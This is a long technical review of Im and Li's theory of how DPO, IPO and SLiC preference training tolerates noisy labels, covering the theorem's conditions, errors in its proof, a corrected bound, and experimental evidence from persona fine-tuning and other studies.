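DPO has the longest limit because the logistic loss has the least curvature, but all of these training periods are short. Im and Li's full theorem for noisy labels requires δ to be below 0.01. With DPO, the margins then stay below about 0.01, so the odds of Yes against No change by at most about 10%, and the loss falls by less than 1% of its initial value. A useful preference run involves far more training. The lemma assumes the worst case at every step, so in practice the boundary may stay close to its initial position for much longer.

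SLiC's value of D is a convention, since the hinge loss has a corner at a margin of 1 and no second derivative there. Below that corner its slope is exactly −1 for both correct and flipped labels. Every pair therefore keeps the same weight in the gradient, u grows linearly, and the boundary does not move until some training margin reaches 1. Im and Li calculate that margins grow no faster than 2β/τ, which leads to the limit in the table, but the correct figure is 2β²/τ. At β = 0.1, no margin can reach 1 before time 50τ, for any δ. With δ = 0.01 the published limit is 0.05τ, a thousand times shorter than necessary.

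Real training differs from the lemma in the length of the embeddings and in the optimiser. Embeddings of length L instead of 1 divide the DPO and IPO limits by L², which is almost 20,000 for a length of 140. The margins also grow L² times faster, so the largest possible margins in the table stay the same. AdamW rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its first step has almost the same size in every coordinate. The direction of that step is then determined by the signs of the coordinates of the difference between the means, and their relative sizes are lost. DPO, IPO and SLiC still start in the same direction under AdamW, and also at the same speed, because the rescaling removes the factor f′(0).

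### Many concepts with clean labels

Before adding label noise, Im and Li (2025) used the margin equation to study a model that learns several concepts at once. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, a revised and retitled version of their 2024 paper on DPO, covers K concepts, such as personas. Each concept has two clusters of embeddings, one for statements that fit it and one for statements that do not, with Q training examples per cluster. Each embedding is the sum of a part common to all concepts, a part of length 1 that points one way or the other along the concept's own direction, and random scatter. The directions of different concepts are at right angles to each other.

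The margin equation shows why learning slows as the number of concepts grows. If we ignore the scatter and the common part, a prompt has zero similarity with examples of other concepts, so only the 2Q examples of its own concept move its margin. Those examples are 1/K of the training set, and the loss averages over the whole set. Under DPO, the margin therefore initially grows at a rate of about β²/(Kτ), so reaching the same margin takes about eight times as long with eight concepts as with one. By the same reasoning, random label flips would multiply this rate by 1 − 2ε on average, although the paper proves its theorems only for clean labels.

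Slower growth does not by itself cause errors, because a small positive margin still counts as correct. The theorem covers training up to a time of about 22Kτ for β = 0.1. By then every training margin lies between 0.027 and log 3 (about 1.1), so the model orders all the training pairs correctly. Im and Li note that training up to this point cannot reverse the model's own preference if the reference model made the rejected response more than 3^(1/β) times as probable as the preferred one. With β = 0.1, that ratio is about 59,000.

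For new pairs, the theorem gives, with high probability over the training sample,

R ≤ 2KQ² e^(−Q/45).

With ten concepts, this bound falls below 5% at about 880 examples per cluster. Doubling the number of concepts raises the requirement by only about 35 examples per cluster, because the required Q grows only with the logarithm of K. Im and Li call this a scaling law. The persona data have too few examples for the bound to be informative. With 450 training examples per cluster, the bound for a single concept is about 18, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

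The dependence on Q also comes from an assumption about the clusters. In the general bound, the exponent depends on how widely the embeddings scatter. The theorem gets the exponent Q/45 by assuming that the standard deviation in each direction is at most 1/(4√Q), so larger samples must come from tighter clusters. If the scatter stayed the same, more examples would leave the exponent unchanged, and the factor Q² would make the bound worse. The formula is therefore weak evidence about how much data a developer needs per concept.

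Another condition limits the common part of the embeddings, and the limit is stricter when more concepts share response tokens. For eight personas that all share Yes and No, the condition would allow a cosine similarity of less than 0.04 between the embeddings of different personas. Im and Li report that the average similarity in Llama-3.1-8B is high, and present this as confirmation that a common part exists. After they subtract the common part, the similarities are close to zero, which supports the assumption that concepts are orthogonal.

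Their experiments test the predicted trend in K. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen personas, first changing only the last layer and then all the parameters. In both cases, the margins on training and test statements grew more slowly when there were more personas. They also fine-tuned two other models in full, with these results at the end of training:

| Personas | Mistral-7B: test error | Mistral-7B: training margin | Qwen3-8B: test error | Qwen3-8B: training margin |
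|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.99 | 0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

A straight line in K explains 95% of the variation in test error for Mistral, 99% for Qwen and 97% for Llama. This agrees with the factor K in the bound, but the fits for Mistral and Qwen rest on four points each, and each point used a different set of personas, some of which may be harder than others. The margins follow the prediction less closely. When the number of personas rose from one to eight, Qwen's training margin fell by a factor of 2.8 and Mistral's by only 13%. Mistral's margins had also passed log 3 by then, so the theorem no longer covered its runs.

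## The guarantee for noisy labels, its proof and its conditions

The proof of the clean-label theorem tracks every training margin and shows that all of them are positive at the end. This approach doesn't work with noisy labels, because a flipped pair has a positive margin only if the model ranks its two responses in the wrong order. For noisy labels, Im and Li track the decision boundary instead. They argue that flips rotate it only slightly at the first step, that short training rotates it only slightly further, and that almost all new embeddings lie too far from the boundary to end up on the wrong side.

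The noisy-label guarantee covers one concept instead of the many covered by the clean-label theorem, and it applies to much less training. For a single concept and β = 0.1, the clean-label guarantee in Im and Li's earlier paper holds until about time 22τ, whereas the noisy-label guarantee for DPO ends before time τ.

### Embeddings as directions

Im and Li treat embeddings as directions because Llama's final normalisation layer gives them nearly equal lengths. Under the von Mises–Fisher model, an embedding x from a group with mean direction μ splits into two parts:

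x = tμ + √(1 − t²) v.

Here t is the cosine between the embedding and the mean direction, and v is a random unit vector at right angles to μ, with every such direction equally likely. The density of t is proportional to

e^(κt) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2).

The first factor is larger for embeddings closer to the mean. The second measures how much of the sphere lies at a given cosine, and in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere is almost perpendicular to μ. The most likely cosine, t₀, balances the two factors. With d = 512 and γ = 1/2, it is about 0.24, so a typical embedding is 76° away from the mean. The rest of the embedding's length is spread over the 511 directions perpendicular to the mean, with a standard deviation of only about 0.04 in each, so a shift of 0.24 along the mean is still easy to detect.

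The model also assumes that both groups are equally large and equally concentrated, that the prompts are drawn independently, and that the scatter is the same in every direction perpendicular to the mean. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, because real embeddings may vary mostly along a few directions, such as those that track a statement's topic or length. If one of those directions pointed towards the other group, errors would be more common than the model implies.

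### The theorem

Im and Li, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, give an informal version of the theorem in the main text and a formal one in the appendix. The formal version concerns N training pairs, half from each group, with each label flipped independently at rate ε. Gradient flow trains the last layer, starting from the reference model, on a GPO loss with curvature of at most D. The conditions are easier to read with a name for one recurring quantity, the slack:

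g = γ/(5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ.

As before, 2φ is the angle between the mean directions and δ is the angle by which the boundary may turn during training. The theorem requires all of the following, where log is the natural logarithm:

- N ≥ 25 and d ≥ 64
- g > 0
- 0 ≤ tan φ ≤ √(log N)
- 0 < t ≤ sin(δ)τ/(4β²D), where t is now the training time
- 0 ≤ ε ≤ 1/2 − (16/g² + 3/2) · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

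Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²) over the training data, the population risk satisfies

R ≤ c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c. With 1,000 pairs, the stated probability would be 99.6%. Im and Li do not give a value for c, so nobody can evaluate the bound exactly, but the exponential factor shows how sensitive it is to the concentration. With d = 512, the factor is 0.47 for γ = 1/8, about 0.00004 for γ = 1/2, and below 10⁻⁴⁴ for γ = 2.

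N and ε do not appear in the bound on the risk; they determine only whether the theorem applies and with what probability the bound holds. As long as the flip rate is within the permitted range, the bound is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones. The theorem therefore predicts a plateau in the risk, where wrong labels do almost no harm, but it does not show how fast the risk rises beyond that range.

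The exponential improvement with d comes from holding γ fixed. The concentration κ = γd/2 then grows in proportion to d, and the distance between the groups, measured in standard deviations of their scatter, grows like √d. This assumes that the groups are better separated in higher dimensions. If κ is held fixed instead, the exponent 0.4κ²/(d + κ) shrinks as d increases. A developer who moved to a model with longer embeddings would therefore benefit only if the groups also became tighter.

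In the version for uncertain judgements, converting ω into a flip rate requires t₀ > cos φ. This already follows from g > 0, because g > 0 requires cos φ to be less than a fifth of γ/(2 + γ), and t₀ is at least γ/(2 + γ).

### From noisy averages to a bound on the risk

The proof begins with the first gradient step, which for balanced labels follows the difference between the average embeddings of the prompts labelled Yes and No. Let l be the length of a group's expected embedding. It is less than 1 because the scatter cancels, and Im and Li use the bound l ≥ γ/(2 + γ). Since flips shrink the difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε on average, its expected value is

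(1 − 2ε) l (μ₊ − μ₋).

The actual averages also contain random error, and the first lemma limits how far that error can turn the learned direction. Writing q for √(log N / N), it puts the cosine between the noisy difference and μ₊ − μ₋ at no less than

1 − 5/√N − 5q / ((1 − 2ε)γ/(2 + γ) + 2q).

The fraction compares the noise q, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, with the signal, which shrinks as ε approaches one half. The lemma requires ε ≤ 1/2 − (3/2)((2 + γ)/γ)q, and the 3/2 in the theorem comes from this condition.

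The boundary-shift lemma from the previous section then adds at most an angle δ during training.

Next, the proof needs to know how often a new embedding strays far from its own mean. Laplace's method, which approximates an integral by the neighbourhood of its peak, gives an upper bound on the probability that the cosine t falls below some threshold z:

exp{ (d/2) [ γ(z − t₀) + log((1 − z²)/(1 − t₀²)) ] },

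up to a constant factor. Im and Li choose z so that this probability is no larger than the risk they want to guarantee. They start from a typical cosine of at least γ/(2 + γ). A simplification in solving for z uses up two fifths of this amount, and the desired exponent uses up another two fifths. The remaining fifth is the threshold, γ/(5(γ + 2)), which appears as the first term of g.

This part of the published proof contains two slips. First, a factor of order √d is inverted, which makes the stated bound tighter than the argument justifies. This can be fixed because the density of t is log-concave, which gives a smaller bound on the tail. Second, the threshold is slightly too high for very loose groups. At γ = 1/4, the formula above gives a tail of order e^(−0.0052d) at the threshold, but the theorem needs e^(−0.0056d). A different proof, given below, reaches the final result without either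 step.

The last part is geometry. The ideal boundary makes an angle of φ with each mean direction, so an embedding within an angle of φ of its own mean is always on the right side. If the learned boundary has turned by some angle, the safe region shrinks by that angle. In terms of cosines, Im and Li show that the model ranks a new pair correctly if

t ≥ cos φ + 2√s + 2√δ,

where s is the largest amount by which the first lemma allows the cosine to fall short of 1. If the right-hand side is no greater than the threshold, only embeddings in the tail can be on the wrong side, and the tail is as small as the guarantee requires. Solving this inequality for ε gives the permitted range.

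### What happens at a flip rate of one half

The theorem has a second part, which holds for any N, γ and φ. Let R(ε) be the expected population risk over all possible noisy datasets. Then

R(ε) = 1 − R(1 − ε).

This is because, for fixed prompts, each pattern of flips has a mirror image that flips exactly the labels the original leaves unchanged. A pattern has the same probability at flip rate ε as its mirror image has at 1 − ε, so we can match the datasets at the two rates one to one.

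Now compare training on the two datasets. Every training pair has its preferred and rejected responses exchanged, so the response factor R_ij between any two training pairs changes sign twice and stays the same. Measured against their own labels, the training margins therefore follow identical paths. A new pair keeps its correct label, so its response factor with every training pair changes sign once, and its margin moves in exactly the opposite direction. One model is right wherever the other is wrong, and their risks add up to 1. (Ties would break this rule, but they have probability zero once training has begun.)

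Setting ε = 1/2 gives R = 1/2. Differentiating the equation twice gives R″(ε) = −R″(1 − ε), so R″ is zero at ε = 1/2. The risk curve therefore has no curvature there, and Im and Li describe its final approach to one half as roughly linear.

The length of the straight stretch depends on the data. In an extreme case, all the embeddings of a group coincide and the two groups point in opposite directions. Every label then bears on the same question, so the model gets everything right if most labels are correct and everything wrong otherwise. With 1,001 pairs, the expected risk is 50% at a flip rate of 0.5, about 26% at 0.49, 10% at 0.48 and under 0.1% at 0.45. As the flip rate falls from 0.5, the curve is close to straight for the first percentage point or so and then bends sharply towards zero. The straight stretch is longer with looser groups or fewer pairs.

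For uncertain labels, the mirror image of ω is −ω. Replacing ω with −ω swaps the two responses' chances of winning, so the equivalent flip rate changes from ε_ω to 1 − ε_ω. The rest of the argument is the same.

Unlike the bound on the risk, this result does not depend on the von Mises–Fisher distribution, and it holds beyond the early phase because the two runs remain opposites for as long as training continues. It does require the embeddings to stay fixed. If training changes the whole network, reversing every label reverses the first small step, but later steps also change the embeddings, so the two runs may not remain exact opposites.

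### How the number of pairs depends on noise and concentration

In Im and Li's summary, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε matches the earlier Gaussian example, in which N and ε mattered only through N(1 − 2ε)². The concentration affects this requirement through l, because the useful part of the first step has a length proportional to (1 − 2ε)l. For loose groups l is about γ/2, so halving either γ or 1 − 2ε requires four times as many pairs.

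The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² also appears in results that don't rely on short training. Chowdhury and colleagues study a corrected version of DPO and show that the gap between the trained policy and the best one is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where n is the number of pairs and d the number of policy parameters. To keep this bound constant, n must grow in proportion to d/(1 − 2ε)². A higher dimension therefore increases the data requirement in their result, whereas it strengthens the bound of Im and Li, who hold γ fixed.

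The theorem's actual requirement is much steeper in γ than the summary suggests. Leaving aside the small 3/2 term, the permitted range of ε is equivalent to

N / log N ≥ 1024 (2 + γ)² / (γ² (1 − 2ε)² g⁴).

The slack g is at most γ/(5(γ + 2)), so it shrinks with γ. For loose groups, g⁴ contributes another four powers of γ, so N must grow at least as fast as 1/γ⁶. Halving the concentration then multiplies the required number of pairs by about 64.

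### What the conditions demand in numbers

The informal version of the theorem requires a "sufficiently large" φ and uses O-notation, which omits the constants. With the constants included, no existing preference dataset can meet the conditions.

Because γ/(5(γ + 2)) is always less than 1/5, g can be positive only if cos φ is below 1/5. The angle between the two means then exceeds 157°, so the groups point in almost opposite directions. A cosine below 1/5 also means that tan φ is above √24, or about 4.9. The theorem requires tan φ ≤ √(log N), so log N must exceed 24, and N must exceed e²⁴, or about 26 billion pairs.

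That is the limit for infinitely tight groups, and the table covers realistic concentrations. Its last column drops the condition on tan φ and gives the number of pairs at which the permitted range of ε first includes zero. It takes cos φ and δ as zero, which makes the requirement as mild as possible.

| Concentration γ | Smallest angle between the means | Pairs needed to satisfy the condition on tan φ | Pairs needed for ε = 0 without that condition |
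|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 175° | 10²⁷¹ | 260 billion |
| 1 | 172° | 10⁹⁷ | 11 billion |
| 2 | 169° | 10⁴³ | 840 million |
| 10 | 161° | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 33 million |
| no limit | 157° | 26 billion | 10 million |

Even the most favourable entry, 10 million pairs, allows only entirely clean labels. A flip rate of 25% would take about 45 million pairs in the same idealised case. With all the conditions kept, the threshold is higher than either of the last two columns indicates. At just over 26 billion pairs, the means can be only just far enough apart to satisfy both conditions on φ, so g is close to zero and the permitted range of ε is empty. The range first includes ε = 0 at about a trillion pairs.

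By comparison, a persona in Im and Li's experiments has about 900 training statements, and the preference stage of Olmo 3 used at most 260,000 pairs. Im and Li's simulations, with means 120° apart and up to 2,000 pairs, don't satisfy the conditions either. The experiments can therefore show whether risk follows the predicted pattern, but they don't test the theorem under its own conditions.

Im and Li suggest that developers check the concentration and separation of their embeddings before training, and switch to a noise-aware method if either is low. This is sensible, since loose or overlapping groups do make noise more harmful. But the theorem can't supply a cut-off for what counts as low, because it would classify every real dataset as unsafe.

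### Why the conditions are so strict

Most of the strictness comes from the geometric step, which treats every deviation from the mean as if it pointed straight at the boundary. For groups with d = 512, γ = 1/2 and means 120° apart (φ = 60°), a typical embedding has a cosine of 0.24 with its own mean. The worst-case rule requires at least cos φ = 0.5, so it cannot certify even a typical embedding.

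Such an embedding crosses the ideal boundary only if it deviates towards the other group by more than t₀ tan φ, or about 0.41. This is more than nine times the standard deviation in that direction, which is about 0.043. Some embeddings have an unusually low cosine with their mean, which makes crossing easier. Including those, the error rate of the ideal boundary is around one in a million.

Another reason the first lemma is loose is that it allows the cosine between the learned and true directions to fall short of 1 by an amount proportional to the ratio of noise to signal, when the true shortfall is proportional to the square of that ratio. For a small angle α between the directions, the shortfall is only about α²/2, so converting the cosine back into an angle requires a square root. The permitted error in the angle therefore shrinks like N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2), which is why the data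 requirement includes the fourth power of g. For example, with 2,000 pairs, γ = 2, a 20% flip rate and nearly opposite means, the typical error in direction is about 3°, but the lemma allows 81°.

Two other conditions are stricter than the argument needs:

- The upper limit on tan φ has no statistical purpose. The proof uses it only to replace a term of order tan φ/√(N log N) with one of order 1/√N. As a side effect, it excludes means that point in exactly opposite directions, for which tan φ is infinite, although this is the easiest case to learn.
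- The slack g includes a deduction of 2√δ for the turning of the boundary. Turning by an angle δ can raise the required cosine by at most δ. With that smaller deduction, δ could be almost 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the permitted training time would be about 20 times as long.

Some of the difficulty also comes from the ambitious target for the risk, because the desired exponent takes up two fifths of the typical cosine. With a weaker guarantee, whose target exponent was close to zero, the means would have to be only about 106° apart for very tight groups, and the condition on tan φ would no longer matter. The worst-case geometry would still require nearly 100,000 pairs before the permitted range of ε included zero.

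### An error in the first lemma and a different proof

The first lemma also contains a mistake that affects the size of the noise. It bounds the average tangential component, which is the part of the averaged embeddings at right angles to the mean direction, by 4/N. These parts point in independent random directions, and the average of N/2 independent unit vectors has a length of about √(2/N). With 2,000 pairs, this length is 0.032, but the lemma's bound is 0.002. √(2/N) is larger than 4/N whenever N exceeds 8, so the mistake affects every dataset the theorem covers.

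The lemma needs the larger allowance because the angle between the learned and true directions depends on the total over all directions. An allowance of order 1/N would be reasonable for the component along one fixed direction, at least when N is not much larger than d.

The theorem still holds after the correction. The proof already includes fluctuations of order √(log N / N), which is larger than √(2/N) for N ≥ 25, so the correction can change constants but not the form of the result. Another argument, which Im and Li do not give, avoids the lemma. It treats the scatter as random instead of assuming the worst direction, and it has two parts.

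The first part bounds the error in the learned direction. The first gradient step is proportional to the sum of N independent vectors, one per pair, each of length 1. Divide this sum by N/2. Its expected value is (1 − 2ε)l(μ₊ − μ₋), which has length 2(1 − 2ε)l sin φ. The expected size of the random error is at most 2/√N. By McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent inputs strays from its average, the error exceeds 2/√N + √(8 log N / N) with probability at most 1/N. The learned direction is then within an angle α of the true one, where

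sin α = (1 + √(2 log N)) / (√N (1 − 2ε) l sin φ).

This also covers the case in which flips leave more labels on one side than on the other, because the sum includes that imbalance.

The second part bounds the probability that a new embedding falls on the wrong side of a given boundary. Let a be the cosine between the direction perpendicular to the boundary and the embedding's own mean. For a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a Chernoff bound, which replaces a tail probability with the average of an exponential, has a closed form. Combined with the inequality l ≥ γ/(2 + γ), it gives an error probability of at most exp(−a²dγ²/(4(2 + γ))). For the ideal boundary, a equals sin φ. Errors in the first direction and later turning reduce it to no less than sin(φ − α − δ), so that

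R ≤ exp( −sin²(φ − α − δ) · dγ²/(4(2 + γ)) ),

with probability at least 1 − 1/N, provided α + δ is smaller than φ.

Whenever the original conditions hold, φ is above 78° and α + δ is below 1°, so the sin² term is above 0.9. The new bound is then stronger than the theorem's, even with c = 1, so the theorem is correct as stated despite the errors in its proof. The new version also needs no upper limit on tan φ. For a given angle between the means, its data requirement really is of order 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to a logarithmic factor.

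The guarantee is useful for datasets of ordinary size, at least in the idealised model. The table uses d = 512, an angle of 120° between the means, a flip rate of 20% and δ = 0.01. It uses the slightly sharper lower bound γ/(1 + √(1 + γ²)) for l.

| Concentration γ | Pairs | Largest possible α | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2,000 | above 60° | none |
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 26° | 2% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 31° | 0.005% |
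| 2 | 2,000 | 20° | below 10⁻²² |

With γ = 2 and 2,000 pairs, the bound stays below 1% up to a flip rate of about 0.36. This supports Im and Li's main qualitative prediction, that risk stays very low up to high flip rates when the groups are tight and well separated.

The new version still doesn't cover the measured embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B. If the two groups of a well separated persona are about 8° apart, φ is only 4°, and α must be smaller still. At a flip rate of 20%, an α that small would require more than five million pairs. The obstacle is now the large component that both groups share, rather than a loose step in the proof. Because of this component, a small excess of labels on one side can rotate the first boundary too far. A guarantee for such embeddings would require removing the common component, balancing the labels, or accounting for training beyond the first direction.

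## Tests of the guarantee on synthetic data and language models

According to the theory, accuracy should stay flat at low flip rates and then fall almost linearly to 50%. The flat part should be longer when the groups are tighter and better separated, and when there are more training pairs. Im and Li looked for this pattern in simulations and in fine-tuned language models. They also checked whether the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B resemble their mathematical model.

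### Do real embeddings fit the model?

Im and Li took the embedding at the end of each persona statement. The embeddings' average length was 139.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. The lengths are similar mostly because Llama's final normalisation layer scales every embedding to a length of 64, the square root of its dimension, then multiplies each coordinate by a weight that is the same for every text.

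The cosine between an embedding and its group's mean averaged 0.956. Under the von Mises–Fisher model, this corresponds to a concentration γ of about 22, 11 times the highest value in the simulations.

Embeddings can have a high cosine with their own group's mean even when the two groups are close together. If all embeddings share a large component, as Im and Li found in their earlier paper on many concepts, each embedding has a high cosine with both means. The means appear to be only about 8° apart for the better separated persona. At that angle, a typical embedding would have a cosine of 0.956 with its own group's mean and about 0.947 with the other group's.

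The check doesn't test the shape of the distribution either. If the von Mises–Fisher model were right, the cosines of individual embeddings in a group would have a standard deviation of about 0.001. Im and Li's reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0095, but they seem to have calculated it from the averages for each persona. If so, it shows only that some personas form tighter groups than others. If they calculated it from individual statements instead, the cosines vary about ten times as much as the model predicts.

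### Simulations with artificial embeddings

Im and Li drew artificial embeddings from two von Mises–Fisher distributions in 512 dimensions, with 120° between the mean directions. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025 and trained a linear model by gradient descent for ten epochs (passes over the data). In one set of runs, they used 2,000 training pairs and concentrations γ of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2. In the other, they fixed γ at 1/2 and used 200, 600 or 2,000 pairs. They ran every setting 100 times and measured accuracy on 2,000 new samples.

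The reported results follow the same pattern for DPO, IPO and SLiC. With tight groups, accuracy stayed close to its clean-label level over a wide range of flip rates. Accuracy fell at lower flip rates when the groups were loose or there were few training pairs, and the decline was roughly linear near a flip rate of one half.

Im and Li plot these results as curves but don't list the accuracies. The table shows roughly where the flat part should end. It gives the accuracy that the first gradient direction alone would reach with 2,000 pairs, calculated separately using a normal approximation for the scatter.

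| Concentration γ | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 87% | 84% | 80% | 70% | 61% |
| 1/4 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 85% |
| 1/2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

At γ = 1/2 and a flip rate of 0.45, the same calculation gives 90% with 200 pairs and 98% with 600. A long plateau therefore needs only hundreds or thousands of pairs in this setting, although the theorem's conditions require many millions.

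The simulations can't test the size of the bound. At γ = 2, the bound is far too small to check, because 100 runs with 2,000 test samples each can't detect error rates much below one in 100,000. At γ = 1/8, the bound is so weak that it is easy to satisfy. The simulations also don't test the theorem's time limit, because every run lasted ten epochs.

For uncertain labels, Im and Li placed the two means in opposite directions, because their conversion from ω to a flip rate requires a wide angle between them. The uncertain labels then behave much like random flips, because the true reward gap depends only on the cosine between an embedding and its own mean, and that cosine hardly varies in tight groups. At γ = 1/2 and an average flip rate of 20%, most embeddings have a flip probability between 16% and 24%. A smaller angle would have produced more borderline cases and a harder test.

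### Fine-tuning on two personas

In the language-model experiments, Im and Li trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on one persona at a time. The Yes and No embeddings lie close together for "desire to remove safety precautions" and further apart for "willingness to make acausal trades". Im and Li raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, tried both random flips and uncertain labels, and averaged ten runs for each loss. They used AdamW with β = 0.1, a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 100. With about 900 training statements, two epochs amount to 18 optimiser steps. (The main text mentions one epoch, but the list of hyperparameters gives two.)

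Accuracy on the safety-precautions persona began to fall at a lower flip rate than on the acausal-trades persona, and it declined almost linearly. Once accuracy on the acausal-trades persona began to fall, it dropped more steeply towards 50%. Im and Li report these trends for all three losses and both kinds of noise.

This is encouraging because the runs depart from the theory in several ways. They used AdamW instead of gradient flow, and they trained every layer, which also moves the embeddings. In an earlier study of Llama-2-7B, *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024), DPO generally pushed the two groups further apart and made them tighter relative to the distance between them. The separation before training may therefore understate how well a model can tell the groups apart later.

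Two personas are too few to isolate the effect of separation, since they also differ in topic and wording. Each test set is also small, with about 100 statements (ten per cent of a persona's total), so an accuracy of 95% has a sampling error of about two percentage points. Averaging the ten runs doesn't remove this error if they all used the same test statements. A small decline within the flat part could easily go unnoticed.

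The uncertain labels also depend partly on when Im and Li stopped training the linear classifier that stands in for the true reward. The classifier has 4,096 inputs, and one of that size can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 statements perfectly. Its scores then keep growing as training continues, which changes the value of ω needed for a given flip rate.

Im and Li also compared three Llama models. The distance between the Yes and No means was 3.3, 5.1 and 7.2 for the safety-precautions persona, and 10.3, 18.3 and 19.5 for the acausal-trades persona. The distance depended more on the persona than on the model, since the largest distance for safety precautions was below the smallest for acausal trades.

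All the persona runs used about 900 statements, so only the simulations tested the benefit of more data. The persona runs used one-word responses, and neither kind of experiment covered responses of ordinary length.

### Tests by other researchers

Other studies have tested parts of the prediction in different settings. The most complete range of flip rates comes from *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), which trained a text-embedding model instead of a chatbot. Each of its 750 training examples contained a text that expresses the same preference and a distractor on the same subject with the opposite stance. Swapping the two in a random share of examples reduced accuracy on hard test cases as follows:

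| Share swapped | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 64% | 49% | 35% | 17% |

Swapping the first 10% of preference labels lowered accuracy by three points, and each further 10%, up to one half, lowered it by seven on average. The resulting curve resembles the predicted one, though its flat part is short. The results also come close to Im and Li's symmetry rule, which predicts accuracies of 36% and 23% when 70% and 90% of labels are swapped. Exact agreement was unlikely because this training changed the embeddings.

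There is less evidence on sample size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the scaling trend predicted by its theory persisted when a third of the labels were wrong, though the fit was slightly looser. The theory requires more comparisons before the trend appears in noisy data. This is consistent with more data making up for noise, but a test at one noise level can't show whether the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/(1 − 2ε)².

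Reward models also tolerate moderate noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of the labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84% to 80%. Accuracy on safety questions was robust even to heavy noise, which the paper attributes to a clearer signal in safety preferences. That explanation would fit the theory, but robustness alone doesn't establish that the signal is clearer.

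Long responses are harder to test because the usual datasets already contain wrong labels. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied both of Im and Li's noise models to Anthropic's HH conversations. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, reversing a random 20% of all labels raises the rate to 35%, not 45%, because some reversals correct earlier mistakes. Such an experiment starts well above a flip rate of zero, so it can miss the flat part of the curve. Measures of the responses themselves may also be more sensitive to label noise than ranking accuracy is. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, DPO trained on noisy labels had a win rate of 35–46% against DPO trained on clean labels.

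### Measuring separation before choosing a loss

Im and Li advise checking the embeddings first and switching to a noise-aware loss if the groups are loose or poorly separated. Their experiments only partly support this advice. They show that poor separation is associated with greater sensitivity to noise, but they don't compare ordinary losses with noise-aware ones, which Im and Li leave to future work.

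The distance between the means is also unreliable on its own. It depends on the length of a model's embeddings, so the same distance can mean different things in different models. Sampling error also inflates it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typical embedding lies about 41 from its group's mean, so the averages of 500 embeddings from each group would be about 2.6 apart even if the true means were the same. The smallest distance in the comparison of Llama models, 3.3, could be mostly sampling error if that model's embeddings scatter as much. Developers can check this by shuffling the labels and measuring the distance again.

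Wrong labels also shrink the measured distance. Its expected value is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 25% halves it. A small distance may therefore come from groups that really overlap, from wrong labels, or from both. Developers with noisy data can't easily tell which, whereas Im and Li had nearly clean labels.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, measured separation on ordinary preference data. They compared the internal activations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models for chosen and rejected responses. The two groups mostly overlapped but had distinct means, which coincided when the researchers shuffled the labels. Separation depended more on the dataset than on the model, as in Im and Li's comparison. It was weaker on HH-RLHF than on other datasets, which Galatolo and Beloucif attribute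 to HH-RLHF's noisier labels.

Their results also show that the distance between group means can overstate how well a classifier will separate the groups. They report that the means were 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations apart in the full activation space. If normally distributed groups were that far apart along one direction, a linear classifier could reach at least 90% accuracy. Their classifiers reached only about 60% on new HH-RLHF examples and just above 75% on Nectar, another preference dataset.

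Accuracy on held-out examples is therefore a better diagnostic than distance, if developers allow for errors in the held-out labels. If 25% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong at random, an observed accuracy of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 70%. Developers should also measure accuracy on the model they intend to train, because earlier training can change how far apart the means are. On standard datasets, Galatolo and Beloucif found that the means were up to 40% further apart after instruction tuning and preference training. On PRISM, which collects preferences from people in many countries, the same stages reduced the separation or removed it.

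Im and Li's 2024 study showed that the first DPO update on several behaviours follows the average of their mean differences, so well separated behaviours influence it most. In their experiments, the model learned those behaviours faster and the others more slowly. A single measure of separation for a mixed dataset could therefore hide a poorly separated behaviour that remains vulnerable to noise.

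Good separation also gives no protection against systematic errors. In the same study, Im and Li reversed all the labels and trained the models again. Models that had already gone through DPO, and so had better separated embeddings, learned the reversed preferences faster than the original model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found a related problem with flips that depend on the features of a pair. Accuracy fell faster on HH_Golden, a dataset with a large gap between chosen and rejected responses, than on UltraFeedback, where the gap is smaller. This is partly because accuracy on HH_Golden started higher and had further to fall, but separation alone would have suggested that HH_Golden was the safer dataset.

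## What happens when training continues past the early phase

The guarantee for noisy labels covers training only while the margins are still tiny, and real preference runs continue well past that point. After that, the effect of wrong labels depends on whether training averages over many labels or fits each one separately.

### The limits with unlimited labels

Suppose that careful labellers prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that each label then flips at rate ε. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

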